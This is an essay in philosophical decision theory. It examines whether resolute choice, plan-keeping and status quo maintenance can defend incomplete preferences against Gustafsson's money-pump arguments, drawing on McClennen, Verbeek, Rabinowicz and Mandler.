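# Resolute choice as a defence of incomplete preferences

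## Preferential gaps and how they can be exploited

Resolute choice is the policy of adopting a plan and keeping to it, even at points where one would choose otherwise without the plan. Decision theorists discuss it mostly as a way to avoid money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain kinds of preference are irrational, including incomplete preferences, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Whether resolute choice is a good defence against this argument is disputed, and much depends on exactly how the pump works.

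The charge that incomplete preferences can be exploited matters because it is used to defend Completeness, one of the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational preference under uncertainty, and it holds that a rational agent ranks its options by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms with money pumps, and his arguments for the other three all assume Completeness. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, rejects Completeness both as a norm and as a description of how people think.

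### Why a gap is not indifference

Preference, indifference and preferential gaps can all be defined using one relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if neither is.

Indifference and preferential gaps are hard to tell apart by observing an agent's choices, since in both cases the agent may pick either option and may pick differently next time. Gustafsson points out that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, relabelling all its indifferences as gaps makes it no easier to exploit. For the distinction to matter in practice, gaps must differ from indifference in some further way, and the difference usually given is how they respond to small changes in the options.

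Suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or a long-lost wedding album (B), and does not prefer one to the other. If we add a dollar to the egg, the collector may still not prefer it to the album, despite preferring the egg and a dollar to the egg alone. In that case, the collector was not indifferent between the egg and the album. Someone who is indifferent between two options, such as two envelopes containing $10 each, will prefer whichever one gains a dollar.

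A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, the egg less $1, written A−, is a souring of the egg. The collector prefers A to A−, but also has a gap between A− and B. A large enough charge for the egg would make the collector prefer the album, but a gap requires only that some souring, perhaps a tiny one, leaves the choice unsettled. Gustafsson stipulates this, reasoning that a "gap" that any souring would close can count as indifference for his purposes. He also makes a substantive assumption that if a gap survives a souring of one option, it will survive some souring of the other. An exploiter can therefore sour the album as well as the egg.

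The test tacitly assumes that preference carries across indifference, so that an agent who is indifferent between the egg and the album prefers the egg and a dollar to the album. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) work out which assumption each form of the test needs. The version with an added dollar needs the assumption that if an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it prefers X to Z. The version with a dollar removed needs the assumption that if an agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Both follow from transitivity, the axiom that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.

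Someone who cares more for Completeness than for transitivity can therefore reverse the argument, as Raleigh does. If we assume Completeness, the same judgements about small improvements show that transitivity fails. Raleigh concludes that we cannot decide from the test alone which axiom to give up. That seems right, but it does little to protect the collector. The exploiter needs only an agent that prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either of them. Such an agent is open to the same offers whether we describe its lack of preference as a gap or as intransitive indifference.

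Perhaps the collector does have a preference but cannot tell what it is. Chang (1997), in *Introduction*, discusses a similar worry that Donald Regan raised about value. Very different things are hard to compare, so perhaps we may only conclude that we are unsure which is better. Chang answers with an appointments committee comparing a metaphysician with a moral philosopher. The members read all the written work, canvass opinion across the country, deliberate at length, and judge that neither candidate is more talented. Chang argues that after so much work, this judgement rests on positive evidence and doesn't merely express uncertainty. Chang concludes that the candidates stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par", rather than that they are incomparable. This makes no difference for Completeness, because an agent who regards two options as on a par still neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

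### The single-souring money pump

The example of exploitation also comes from Chang. Someone is about to drink a cup of hot tea when a friend offers to swap it for coffee. The tea and the coffee are incomparable in taste, so the drinker may accept. The friend then offers a cup of cooler, less fresh tea for the coffee. These are also incomparable, so the drinker may accept again. After two apparently justified trades, the drinker has lukewarm tea instead of hot tea. Chang calls a person who can be exploited this way a "merit pump".

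The story leaves open whether the drinker sees the second offer coming. That matters, because a person who loses out to a surprise may have nothing wrong with their preferences. Gustafsson therefore recasts the case as a decision tree, a map of all the choices the agent may face, and supposes that the agent knows the whole tree from the start. He calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. With the egg and the album it looks like this:

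```
node 1 ──── keep the egg ─────────────> A
   │
   └─ move on ─> node 2 ── egg less $1 ─> A−
                    │
                    └───── album ───────> B
```

A choice node is a point at which the agent chooses. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach by following it. This tree has three plans.

| Plan | Result | Is there a plan the collector prefers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
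| Keep the egg | A | No |
| Move on, then take the album | B | No |
| Move on, then take the egg less $1 | A− | Yes, keeping the egg |

The usual method for an agent with foresight is backward induction, which means working out what one would choose at the last node and then treating the earlier choice as a choice between the results. Suppose a collector without gaps prefers the egg to the egg less $1 and prefers both to the album. This collector would take the egg less $1 at node 2, so moving on at node 1 would lose a dollar, and the collector keeps the egg. A collector who is indifferent between the egg and the album is also safe. The missing dollar makes the album the better option at node 2, so moving on leads to the album, which is as good as the egg.

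With the gap restored, the collector has no preference at node 2 between the egg less $1 and the album, and may take either. At node 1 the alternative to keeping the egg is therefore "the egg less $1 or the album, whichever I turn out to pick". The collector does not prefer the egg to the album, so no preference seems to rule out moving on. If the collector moves on and then takes the egg less $1, the result is the third plan in the table. The collector has then lost a dollar for nothing without choosing against a preference at either node.

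A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one, so it is easy to exploit. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction to predict its later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. That protects agents from many money pumps, but here backward induction doesn't predict what the agent will choose at node 2.

Still, the collector need not lose, since they could rationally have kept the egg at node 1 or taken the album at node 2. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. A pump is non-forcing if rationality never prohibits going along but at some step does not require it either. On the reasoning so far, the single-souring pump is non-forcing. It is also an unreliable way to profit, because the exploiter may end up with an egg in place of an album, which need not be a gain for the exploiter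 or a loss for the collector.

Gustafsson thinks the collector should keep the egg at node 1 as a precaution, since moving on cannot lead to anything the collector prefers to the egg and may lead to something worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a fuller argument by elimination. Taking both steps towards the loss is irrational, so if the collector's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It cannot be the choice at node 2, because the egg without the charge is no longer available by then, and only available outcomes should count (a principle called separability). So the choice at node 1 must be irrational. And since the rationality of a choice should not depend on what the agent in fact does afterwards, moving on from node 1 is irrational even for a collector who then takes the album.

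That last step has an awkward consequence. Suppose a collector breaks all ties in favour of family mementoes and is certain of doing so at node 2. Precaution still forbids this collector from setting out for the album, although the collector does not prefer the egg to the album. Gustafsson acknowledges that this result looks puzzling and says that avoiding it would require giving up separability. If having a tie-breaking rule made it irrational to violate the rule at node 2, separability would be false and the argument for precaution would fail.

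If precaution is sound, though, it defeats the single-souring pump, and the case against gaps needs a stronger one. Gustafsson builds a forcing pump with four choice nodes, in which precaution helps lead the agent to the loss.

### From a pump to an argument

A money pump exploits an agent's preferences to make it lose money. Money-pump arguments conclude that such preferences are irrational, but that conclusion requires further premises. For cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) separates the claim that the agent can be exploited from the claim that it is therefore irrational. Philosophers have disputed both claims.

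Gustafsson links exploitation to irrationality with two assumptions. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. The rarity of exploiters is therefore no defence. But the second assumption applies only when the preferences force the violation, so a non-forcing pump does not show that the collector's preferences are irrational, since the collector could have walked away with the egg or the album.

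An agent also cannot defend its preferences by changing them when the exploiter appears. On Gustafsson's view, an agent that has to give up its preferences to escape the money pump has conceded the argument. A successful defence must therefore let the agent keep its preferential gaps without losing the dollar.

Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, describes money-pump arguments and others like them as aimed at the agent's beliefs or preferences, with an exploiter who knows no more than the agent does. The series of trades then only reveals something already wrong at a single time. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, examines this idea for cyclic preferences. He reports an earlier proposal by Gustafsson that removes the trades. The person with the cycle chooses once from all three options, and whichever they choose, there is another they prefer. Levy also quotes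 David Lewis on Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Lewis located the problem in the victim's two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, rather than in the risk of meeting a crooked bookmaker.

Neither the series of trades nor the single choice persuades Levy. Against the single choice, he argues that preferences between pairs of options need not settle what someone prefers among three. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If offered all three, he can happily go to Rome.

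Levy's paper is about cyclic preferences, and the single-choice argument does not apply to preferential gaps. If the collector can choose one of the egg, the egg less $1 and the album, the collector can take the egg or the album without passing up anything they prefer. Only the egg less $1 has a preferred alternative, and the collector need not choose it. Lewis's diagnosis does not fit gaps either. The collector's only opinion about swapping the egg for the egg less $1 is that it is a bad swap, and lacking a preference about the two trades that add up to it is not a contrary opinion.

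So if money pumps show that gaps are irrational, they must do so through the agent's behaviour over several choices, which leaves room for a reply about how the agent makes those choices. In the single-souring pump, the reply is that the collector can decide at node 1 to move on and take the album, and then take it at node 2.

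## What resolute choice is

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in a 1985 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more fully in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. As Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, McClennen's resolute agent foresees that it would evaluate its options differently at some later node, but acts on its initial judgement instead.

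In *Connections* (1990), a chapter of the book, McClennen describes his problem as that of an agent who evaluates options in a way that expected utility theory does not allow, and who is therefore liable to make plans and then abandon them. He did not mainly have incomplete preferences in mind, but an agent with preferential gaps also departs from expected utility theory, which raises the question of whether his solution works for gaps too.

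### Three conditions on choosing over time

An example that Lotito takes from the economist Peter Hammond illustrates McClennen's theory. Someone is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does any harm. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But they know that once they have started, they will prefer carrying on to stopping.

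McClennen considers several conditions that a rational agent might be expected to meet in such a case. Three of them matter here.

- Dynamic consistency: unless the agent learns something new, what it finds acceptable at a later node matches what its acceptable plans prescribed for that node at the outset.
- Separability: the agent judges its options at a node just as it would if the decision began there, with no earlier choices and no abandoned branches.
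- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence: the same plans are acceptable whether the agent chooses a whole plan in a single act or makes each choice when it comes up.

An agent who meets the last condition would aim for the same result with or without a machine that could carry out any plan at the press of a button.

Each condition looks reasonable, and an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory can meet all three, but the potential addict cannot. With the machine, this person would choose to try the drug and then stop. Coincidence requires them to plan the same thing without the machine, and dynamic consistency requires them to find stopping acceptable when the time comes. But separability requires them to judge the choice between stopping and carrying on by itself, and on that basis they prefer to carry on.

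An agent therefore has to give up one of McClennen's conditions, and Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sorts agents by which one they give up. The myopic chooser plans to try the drug and stop, but decides afresh once hooked and carries on, which violates dynamic consistency. (Gustafsson would call this chooser "naive", and keeps "myopic" for an agent who makes no plans at all.) The sophisticated chooser foresees this, rules out "try it and stop" as a plan it couldn't carry out, and never starts. It gives up coincidence, because it would have chosen differently with the machine. The resolute chooser tries the drug and stops, and gives up separability.

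### A resolute agent in a money pump

The potential addict's preferences change during the story, whereas the preferences in a money pump stay the same and cause trouble because of their structure. Gustafsson opens his book with a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The other jobs are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the more prestigious job pays only slightly less, but prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

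A corrupt dean can exploit this cycle by charging for one trade after another, but a candidate who knows which offers are coming can escape the simplest version by looking ahead. Gustafsson therefore uses a decision tree, the Upfront Money Pump, in which looking ahead makes the candidate exploitable. The dean first offers to take a $20 bribe and leave the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C in exchange for A.

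```
node 1 ── pay $20 ──> A−  (full professorship, less $20)
   │
   └─ refuse ─> node 2 ── trade ──> B  (associate)
                   │
                   └─ refuse ─> node 3 ── trade ──> C  (assistant)
                                   │
                                   └─ refuse ─────> A  (full professorship)
```

The bribe is small enough that the candidate still prefers A− to B, and still prefers C to A−.

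A sophisticated candidate reasons backwards from the last choice. At node 3 they would take C, since they prefer it to A. Refusing at node 2 therefore leads to C, and they prefer B to C, so at node 2 they would take B. Refusing at node 1 therefore leads to B, and they prefer A− to B. So they pay the $20, although they could have had the same job for free by refusing at all three nodes.

The resolute candidate plans to say no three times and keeps to the plan. This means refusing C at node 3, even though the candidate would prefer to make that trade.

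| Chooser | With the drug | With the dean | Condition given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic, planning to keep A | Becomes an addict | Drops the plan at node 3 and takes C | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | Pays $20 for A | Coincidence |
| Resolute, planning to keep A | Tries it and stops | Keeps A for free | Separability |

To see why the sophisticated candidate violates coincidence, we need to know what the candidate would choose from all four outcomes at once. That isn't obvious, because for each outcome the candidate prefers another. Gustafsson considers a rule for such cases that forbids choosing X if you prefer some Y to X and also prefer Y to everything that you prefer X to. This rules out only A−, because the candidate prefers A to A− and also prefers A to B, the only outcome the candidate likes less than A−. So the sophisticated candidate ends up with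 A−, the only outcome that the rule would forbid in a single choice from all four.

### What giving up separability means

Gustafsson's version of separability, which his argument for precaution relied on, makes the rationality of a choice depend only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. McClennen's condition is similar but concerns how the agent evaluates choices rather than which choices are rational. The difference matters when rationality permits more than one choice. If the agent picks the option it had planned to pick merely out of habit, it does not violate Gustafsson's principle. The principle is violated only if the plan makes the other option irrational.

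McClennen's reason for separating the conditions was to answer Hammond, who had argued that anyone who values acts only by their consequences must obey the main axioms of expected utility theory. In *Rationality conditions on dynamic choice* (1990), another chapter of the book, McClennen presents his conditions as one way to break Hammond's principle into parts. Together they imply versions of two axioms. One is the ordering principle, which covers the ranking of options. The other is independence, which requires that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it still prefers it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. (The derivation also uses a modest extra condition: where only one choice is left to make, the agent ranks plans by what they lead to.)

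Because the conditions together imply the axioms, someone who finds a violation of the axioms reasonable can infer that at least one of the conditions is mistaken, as McClennen observes in *Conclusions* (1990). One response, the sophisticated chooser's, is to keep separability and qualify coincidence by counting as available only the plans one would actually carry out. McClennen prefers to give up separability.

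The conditions conflict less sharply in the case of the egg and the album than they do for the addict or the candidate. If the collector chose a whole plan at once, two plans would be acceptable: keep the egg, or move on and take the album. At node 2, separability makes both the album and the egg less $1 acceptable. On Lotito's account, McClennen's dynamic consistency condition requires that whatever an acceptable plan prescribed is still acceptable later, and that nothing else the agent could have planned for becomes acceptable. The collector meets the first requirement, since taking the album is still acceptable at node 2, but violates the second, since taking the egg less $1 is now acceptable too, although the plan that leads to it never was.

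Verbeek's wording of dynamic consistency requires only that acceptable plans stay acceptable. On that wording, the collector can meet all three conditions. The candidate cannot, because by node 3 they positively prefer to abandon the plan of keeping A. The collector's preferences permit the plan of taking the album but don't require the collector to stick to it. A resolute collector sticks to it by still treating the egg less $1 as ruled out at node 2, because it was ruled out at node 1. A collector who regards this as a requirement of rationality rejects separability.

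Dropping separability also makes large decision trees harder to solve. The usual method is dynamic programming, which starts at the last nodes, keeps only the best continuation from each, and works backwards. This relies on the best continuation from a node not depending on the rest of the tree. Without separability it may, so the agent can no longer use dynamic programming, as *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes, and has to compare whole plans. The same paper interprets resolute choice as cooperation between the agent's successive selves.

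### Six ways to be resolute

So far "resolute" describes how an agent behaves, without specifying what in the agent produces that behaviour. Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature for why the candidate refuses C at node 3.

- Counter-preferential: the agent follows its plan even where it prefers not to.
- Revision: on adopting the plan, the agent changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan.
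- Constraint: once it has adopted the plan, the agent is no longer able to depart from it.
- Second-order: the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, but a higher-order preference for steadfastness moves it to follow the plan.
- Fine-grained: the agent cares about keeping its plans, so "A, having kept the plan" counts as a different outcome from plain A.
- Conservative: the agent follows the plan unless it prefers to depart from it.

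Gustafsson traces the revision version to McClennen's work of 1985 and 1990, and cites McClennen's later papers for the second-order and fine-grained versions. Lotito's description, on which the agent knowingly makes a choice it "disprefers", sounds like the counter-preferential version. But McClennen (1988) rejects that reading in a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. He writes that a rational agent never acts against the preferences among actions that it has at the time of choice, though it may act against its preferences over outcomes considered separately from how it came to face them. On this view, the candidate at node 3 would prefer C to A if the two jobs were simply on offer but, having planned to keep A, prefers the act of refusing C.

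### Acting against one's own preference

Gustafsson attributes the counter-preferential version to David Gauthier and Lara Buchak rather than to McClennen. It is the simplest of the six because it changes only what the agent does, not the agent's preferences or abilities.

Gustafsson objects that this is irrational. The outcomes in a decision tree are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If the candidate valued constancy, or felt bad about changing course, the outcomes would have to include that. So when the candidate prefers C to A at node 3, the preference already reflects everything the candidate cares about, and nothing is left that could count in favour of refusing.

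Gauthier replied in 1996 that an agent can judge a plan by comparing what it gets from following the plan with what it would have got without one. The candidate's plan passes this test at node 3. Without a plan, the candidate would have reasoned backwards, paid the bribe and ended up with A−. Following the plan gives A, which the candidate prefers to A−. So even at the point of temptation, the plan has made the candidate better off, and keeping to it serves the candidate's ends.

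Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason at node 1, when the candidate is deciding whether to adopt the plan. But at node 3 the candidate can no longer end up with A−, and the alternative to keeping the plan is C, which the candidate prefers. Comparing the plan with the outcome of never having planned therefore does not show that the plan still serves the candidate's ends. Gustafsson concludes that Gauthier's rationale fails at node 3, the only node where it is needed.

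This answer is strong but not neutral, because it assumes separability, the view that only the outcomes still available at node 3 can bear on what it is rational to do there. Gauthier's test makes sense only for someone who has given up separability. Still, the burden of proof seems to be on Gauthier. The candidate at node 3 knows everything they knew at node 1, wants C more than A, and can have C by saying yes. Gauthier would tell them that refusing serves their ends because they might have been worse off, but that is no longer a risk at node 3.

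The collector, by contrast, can take the album at node 2 without going against any preference. Defending incomplete preferences against this pump therefore doesn't require the counter-preferential version of resolute choice, and the objection to that version doesn't apply.

### Do resolute agents do better?

McClennen's main argument for resolute choice is pragmatic. The sophisticated candidate pays $20 for A, which the resolute candidate gets for free. The resolute drug-taker has some fun and stays healthy, while the sophisticated one stays at home. If the point of being rational is to get what one wants, the approach that reliably gets more of it looks like the rational approach.

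As Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it. Coordinating one's choices over time saves resources that one values at both times and avoids the losses that come from being at odds with oneself. This standard is more demanding than Gauthier's test, because the later self must also be able to endorse the plan.

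Verbeek objects to the form of McClennen and Gauthier's argument because, he says, they treat success as both necessary and sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational. He notes that money-pump arguments also rely on the claim that success is necessary. So a critic of resolute choice can't dismiss success as irrelevant without weakening the money pump too.

Part of Verbeek's case comes from David Velleman, who argues that it begs the question to pick a method of choice by its results. Choosing a method for its results already relies on some method of choice, and the rationality of that method is what was in dispute. Verbeek is hesitant about this argument. It works only if accepting a method is like accepting a belief, which should be judged by whether it is true. A pragmatist will say that accepting a method is more like an action, and that good results are all the justification it needs.

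The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difference. An eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if today you plan to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day or two. Tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, so a sophisticated chooser cannot form the plan. The millionaire will not trust a myopic chooser's plans, so only a resolute chooser gets the money. But the money is a reward for being resolute, whatever the merits of drinking the toxin. To the critic, this looks like being paid to believe that resoluteness is rational, which is no evidence that the belief is true.

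Verbeek quotes a passage from *Assure and Threaten* in which Gauthier (1994) argues that choosing a method is not like forming a belief. A person can see that an ill-supported belief would make their life go better. Verbeek's example is someone in Stalin's Russia who would be safer believing whatever the party claimed. But nobody can see, when acting, both that an action would make their life go better and that it goes against the methods aimed at success. Verbeek replies that Gauthier has compared the wrong things. Success should stand to action as truth stands to belief, so the parallel question is whether someone could knowingly gain *truths* by ignoring the evidence. They could not, because seeing that something is true would itself be evidence for it. If the two cases are parallel, a rational method of choice can sometimes fail, just as a rational belief can be false, and success is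 neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be rational. Verbeek does require a justified belief that the method will succeed.

### When no outcome is best

Verbeek has another objection that bears more directly on money pumps. We can say that the resolute agent succeeds only if we know what counts as success, and with cyclic preferences no outcome is best. The resolute candidate ends up with A, but could have planned to hold out for C, which they prefer to A. If they had C, they would wish for B, and if they had B, they would wish for A. According to Verbeek, McClennen would call an outcome best only if the earlier and later selves could agree on it. The candidate's selves all agree that A is better than A−, and therefore that paying the bribe is a mistake, but they cannot agree on which outcome would have been best.

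Verbeek adds that a best outcome may also be missing because the agent's preferences are incomplete. This is true of the collector, who prefers neither the egg nor the album. But the collector only needs to avoid ending up with something when they could have had an outcome they prefer, and two of their three plans achieve this. These plans are maximal, meaning that the agent prefers no other plan available at the outset. The candidate has no maximal plan, because for every outcome there is another they prefer. The pragmatic argument therefore gives more support to a resolute agent with incomplete preferences than to one with cyclic preferences, even though philosophers usually illustrate resolute choice with cyclic preferences.

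Verbeek considers a criterion much like this one, that a rational method should at least not fail. He finds it attractive but still too strong, since a good method may sometimes fail. This reservation has little force in the collector's case, because nothing is uncertain and the collector can see in advance which plan loses the dollar.

Verbeek thinks that which method is right depends on why the agent has its preferences, rather than on success. He gives three cases with the same structure, in which the agent can take one option at once or move on to choose between two others.

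In the case that favours resoluteness, an agent chooses among three gambles without knowing how likely the possible events are. It wants to minimise its greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what it wins and the most it could have won in the same event.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, all three available | Greatest regret, only A and C available |
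| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

A is the best choice when all three gambles are available, but C looks better than A once the agent has passed up B. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the same cycle as with the candidate's jobs. Verbeek argues that this agent should plan for A and stick to it, because regret is about what one could have had, and the agent could have had B. An agent with these values has its own reason to keep considering the branches of the decision tree it has passed.

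The potential addict should instead be sophisticated and never start. Stopping may take more willpower than they will have, and they would look back on an addiction with regret. Verbeek's remaining case, borrowed from Gauthier, is Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark could protect his present outlook by enrolling in an all-male military school, or he could resolve never to associate with girls. Verbeek thinks Mark should do neither and let his preferences change, as a myopic chooser would.

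These verdicts are plausible, but they depend on facts about willpower, growing up and the value of health that are not in the preferences themselves. A defender of money pumps can also respond to the case of regret by counting the regret as part of the outcome, so that getting A after passing up B is a different outcome from just getting A. Verbeek resists this redescription, but if it is legitimate, his agent is resolute only in the fine-grained sense.

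### The planner's view and the chooser's view

In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (2010), José Luis Bermúdez argues that resolute choice seems right from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. Buchak (2009) lays out the reasoning in a review of Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. We use decision theory to judge, explain and predict what people do, and for those purposes we treat a person as a single agent across time. From that perspective, someone who goes to a bar intending not to drink, and then doesn't drink, has done well. But the person at the bar can only decide by the preferences and beliefs they have at that moment.

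If the person at the bar now has a preference about how much weight to give their earlier decision, they are acting on a present preference and are not really being resolute. If they have no such preference, it is hard to see what could move them to defer to a decision they no longer agree with.

Bermúdez goes further, holding that a theory that cannot guide action cannot set standards for it either. Buchak is not persuaded, because we already assess people on matters they cannot deliberate about, such as whether they have framed a problem sensibly. Resolute choice might therefore be a sound standard for judging a life even if it cannot help the drinker decide at the bar. That would not be enough to defend against a money pump, where the agent loses or saves the dollar by what they do at a particular node. But the dilemma is most serious for an agent who, like the drinker, wants to depart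 from their plan. The collector has no such wish at node 2, so the plan only has to settle a choice that the collector's preferences leave open.

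## Keeping a plan when no preference opposes it

The collector at node 2 needs only the mildest of the six kinds of resoluteness, Gustafsson's Conservative Approach, which lets an agent depart from its plan only if it prefers to. A collector who planned to take the album does not prefer the egg minus $1 to it, so they take the album.

The Conservative Approach doesn't help the job candidate with cyclic preferences. At node 3 the candidate prefers C to A, so the approach lets them drop the plan when they need to keep it. It also doesn't protect an agent from a bad plan. A collector who planned to move on and take the egg less $1 would not prefer the album at node 2, so they would follow the plan and lose the dollar. The agent therefore also needs a rule for choosing plans, and the obvious rule is to adopt only maximal plans. A plan-keeper is an agent that follows both the Conservative Approach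 and this rule.

### Wise choice

Gustafsson finds the Conservative Approach in Rabinowicz's work on "wise choice". In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz argues that foresight and resoluteness are compatible, and seem to conflict only because of two assumptions. Sophisticated choosers assume separability, resolute choosers assume coincidence, and wise choosers assume neither.

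In a later paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz says that a wise chooser goes through the possible plans and treats as feasible only those it expects it would carry out if it adopted them. It then picks a choiceworthy outcome from among the results of the feasible plans and adopts a plan that leads to it. An agent with strong self-control has more feasible plans than one with little. If an agent's resolutions never influence what it does later, wise choice can coincide with sophisticated choice.

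For the potential addict, whether "try it and stop" is feasible depends on whether planning to stop would change how they feel about stopping. The collector doesn't have to change, but only to expect that they will take the album as planned when they don't prefer the egg less $1.

Backward induction permits either choice at node 2, so it doesn't settle whether we can reasonably expect the agent to keep to the plan. Rabinowicz discusses a similar problem in a Swedish paper, *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995), where the agent will at some point face several equally good moves. One solution is to split the problem into one version for each tied move and work backwards separately in each. A plan then counts as feasible if backward induction permits its moves in the version where the agent follows it. This assumes that an agent will follow a plan it has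 begun as long as its moves are no worse than the alternatives. Someone who thinks the agent might depart from the plan anyway can instead treat the tied moves as equally likely.

Rabinowicz's idea is about ties, but it also applies to gaps, since a gap gives the collector no more reason to depart from the plan than a tie would. If we split the problem, the collector can count on getting the album. If we treat the moves as equally likely, moving on gives the collector an equal chance of getting the album or the egg less $1.

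All this concerns what the agent may expect itself to do. Gustafsson finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz also thinks it would be irrational to depart from the plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* suggests that he does not, since it describes resoluteness as desirable but not rationally required. Rabinowicz's reason is that the rationality of a decision depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it decides. The difference between expecting to keep a plan and being rationally required to keep it will matter against Gustafsson's stronger pump.

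### Keeping what one has

Economists who study incomplete preferences have a similar rule, except that the agent defaults to the status quo instead of a plan. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) presents a theory of choice under uncertainty that drops Completeness and adds an "inertia assumption", under which the agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers.

The theory takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under uncertainty, an investor may have to consider a range of probability distributions. If shares do better on some of these and bonds do better on others, Bewley's investor has no preference between them and keeps whichever they already own. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that Bewley added this assumption of inertia because an agent without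 complete preferences could otherwise make a series of decisions that do not fit together. In the published version of his paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley offers three ways to make the assumption precise and tries to defend it as rational.

The economist Michael Mandler defends this policy under the name "status quo maintenance". In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), he argued that a rational agent with incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices. For example, the collector won't swap the egg less $1 for the album, or the album for the egg, but will swap the egg less $1 for the egg. An observer who took each choice to reveal a preference would conclude that the collector's preferences were cyclic. But no series of such choices can leave the collector worse off, because they only accept swaps for something they prefer to what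 they have.

Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, generalises the point, arguing that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless someone offers them an unambiguously better option. This would also explain the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to give up a thing than one would pay to acquire it. Mandler regards this and several similar "anomalies" in behavioural economics as consequences of rationality rather than violations of it. *Choices without preferences* treats status quo maintenance and the sunk cost effect in much the same way. The philosopher Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that status quo maintenance is a reasonable heuristic for people who regard some options as incommensurate in value.

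An agent with incomplete preferences can maintain the status quo without changing those preferences, as a defence of incomplete preferences requires. Behavioural economists usually explain why people hold on to what they have by supposing that their preferences change with their possessions. This amounts to treating the same person with different possessions as different agents. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) points out that it then becomes impossible to judge whether a decision has made the person better or worse off, and contrasts this account with one based on incomplete preferences, which can explain the same behaviour without changing. Someone who maintains the status quo therefore escapes Gustafsson's complaint about agents that have to revise their preferences to avoid exploitation.

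However, plan-keeping has two advantages over status quo maintenance. The first is that it gives the agent more freedom. A collector who starts with the egg and always maintains the status quo will never own the album, even though they do not prefer the egg to it, whereas a plan-keeper can plan to get either one.

The other advantage is foresight. Inertia protects an agent from ending up with something worse than it started with, but not from ending up with something worse than it could have had. Suppose the collector has the egg but owes $2 on it. A creditor offers to cancel $1 of the debt today, or all of it if the collector waits until tomorrow. Today's offer improves on the status quo, so inertia permits the collector to accept it, even though waiting would save them another dollar. Comparing whole plans at the outset avoids this loss.

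### Why a maximal plan never meets a contrary preference

Under the Conservative Approach, an agent abandons a plan whenever it prefers to depart from it. In a large class of cases, an exploiter cannot take advantage of this by building a decision tree in which an agent who keeps to a plan comes to prefer a departure halfway through.

Suppose an agent faces a decision tree with finitely many nodes and no chance events, so that each plan leads to one outcome. Suppose also that the agent knows the whole tree, that its preferences stay the same throughout, and that its strict preferences are transitive.

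The agent then has at least one maximal plan. It can find one by starting with any plan and switching whenever it prefers the outcome of another. By transitivity, it prefers each new outcome to all the earlier ones, so it never returns to any of them. Since there are finitely many plans, the search must stop, and it can stop only at a maximal plan.

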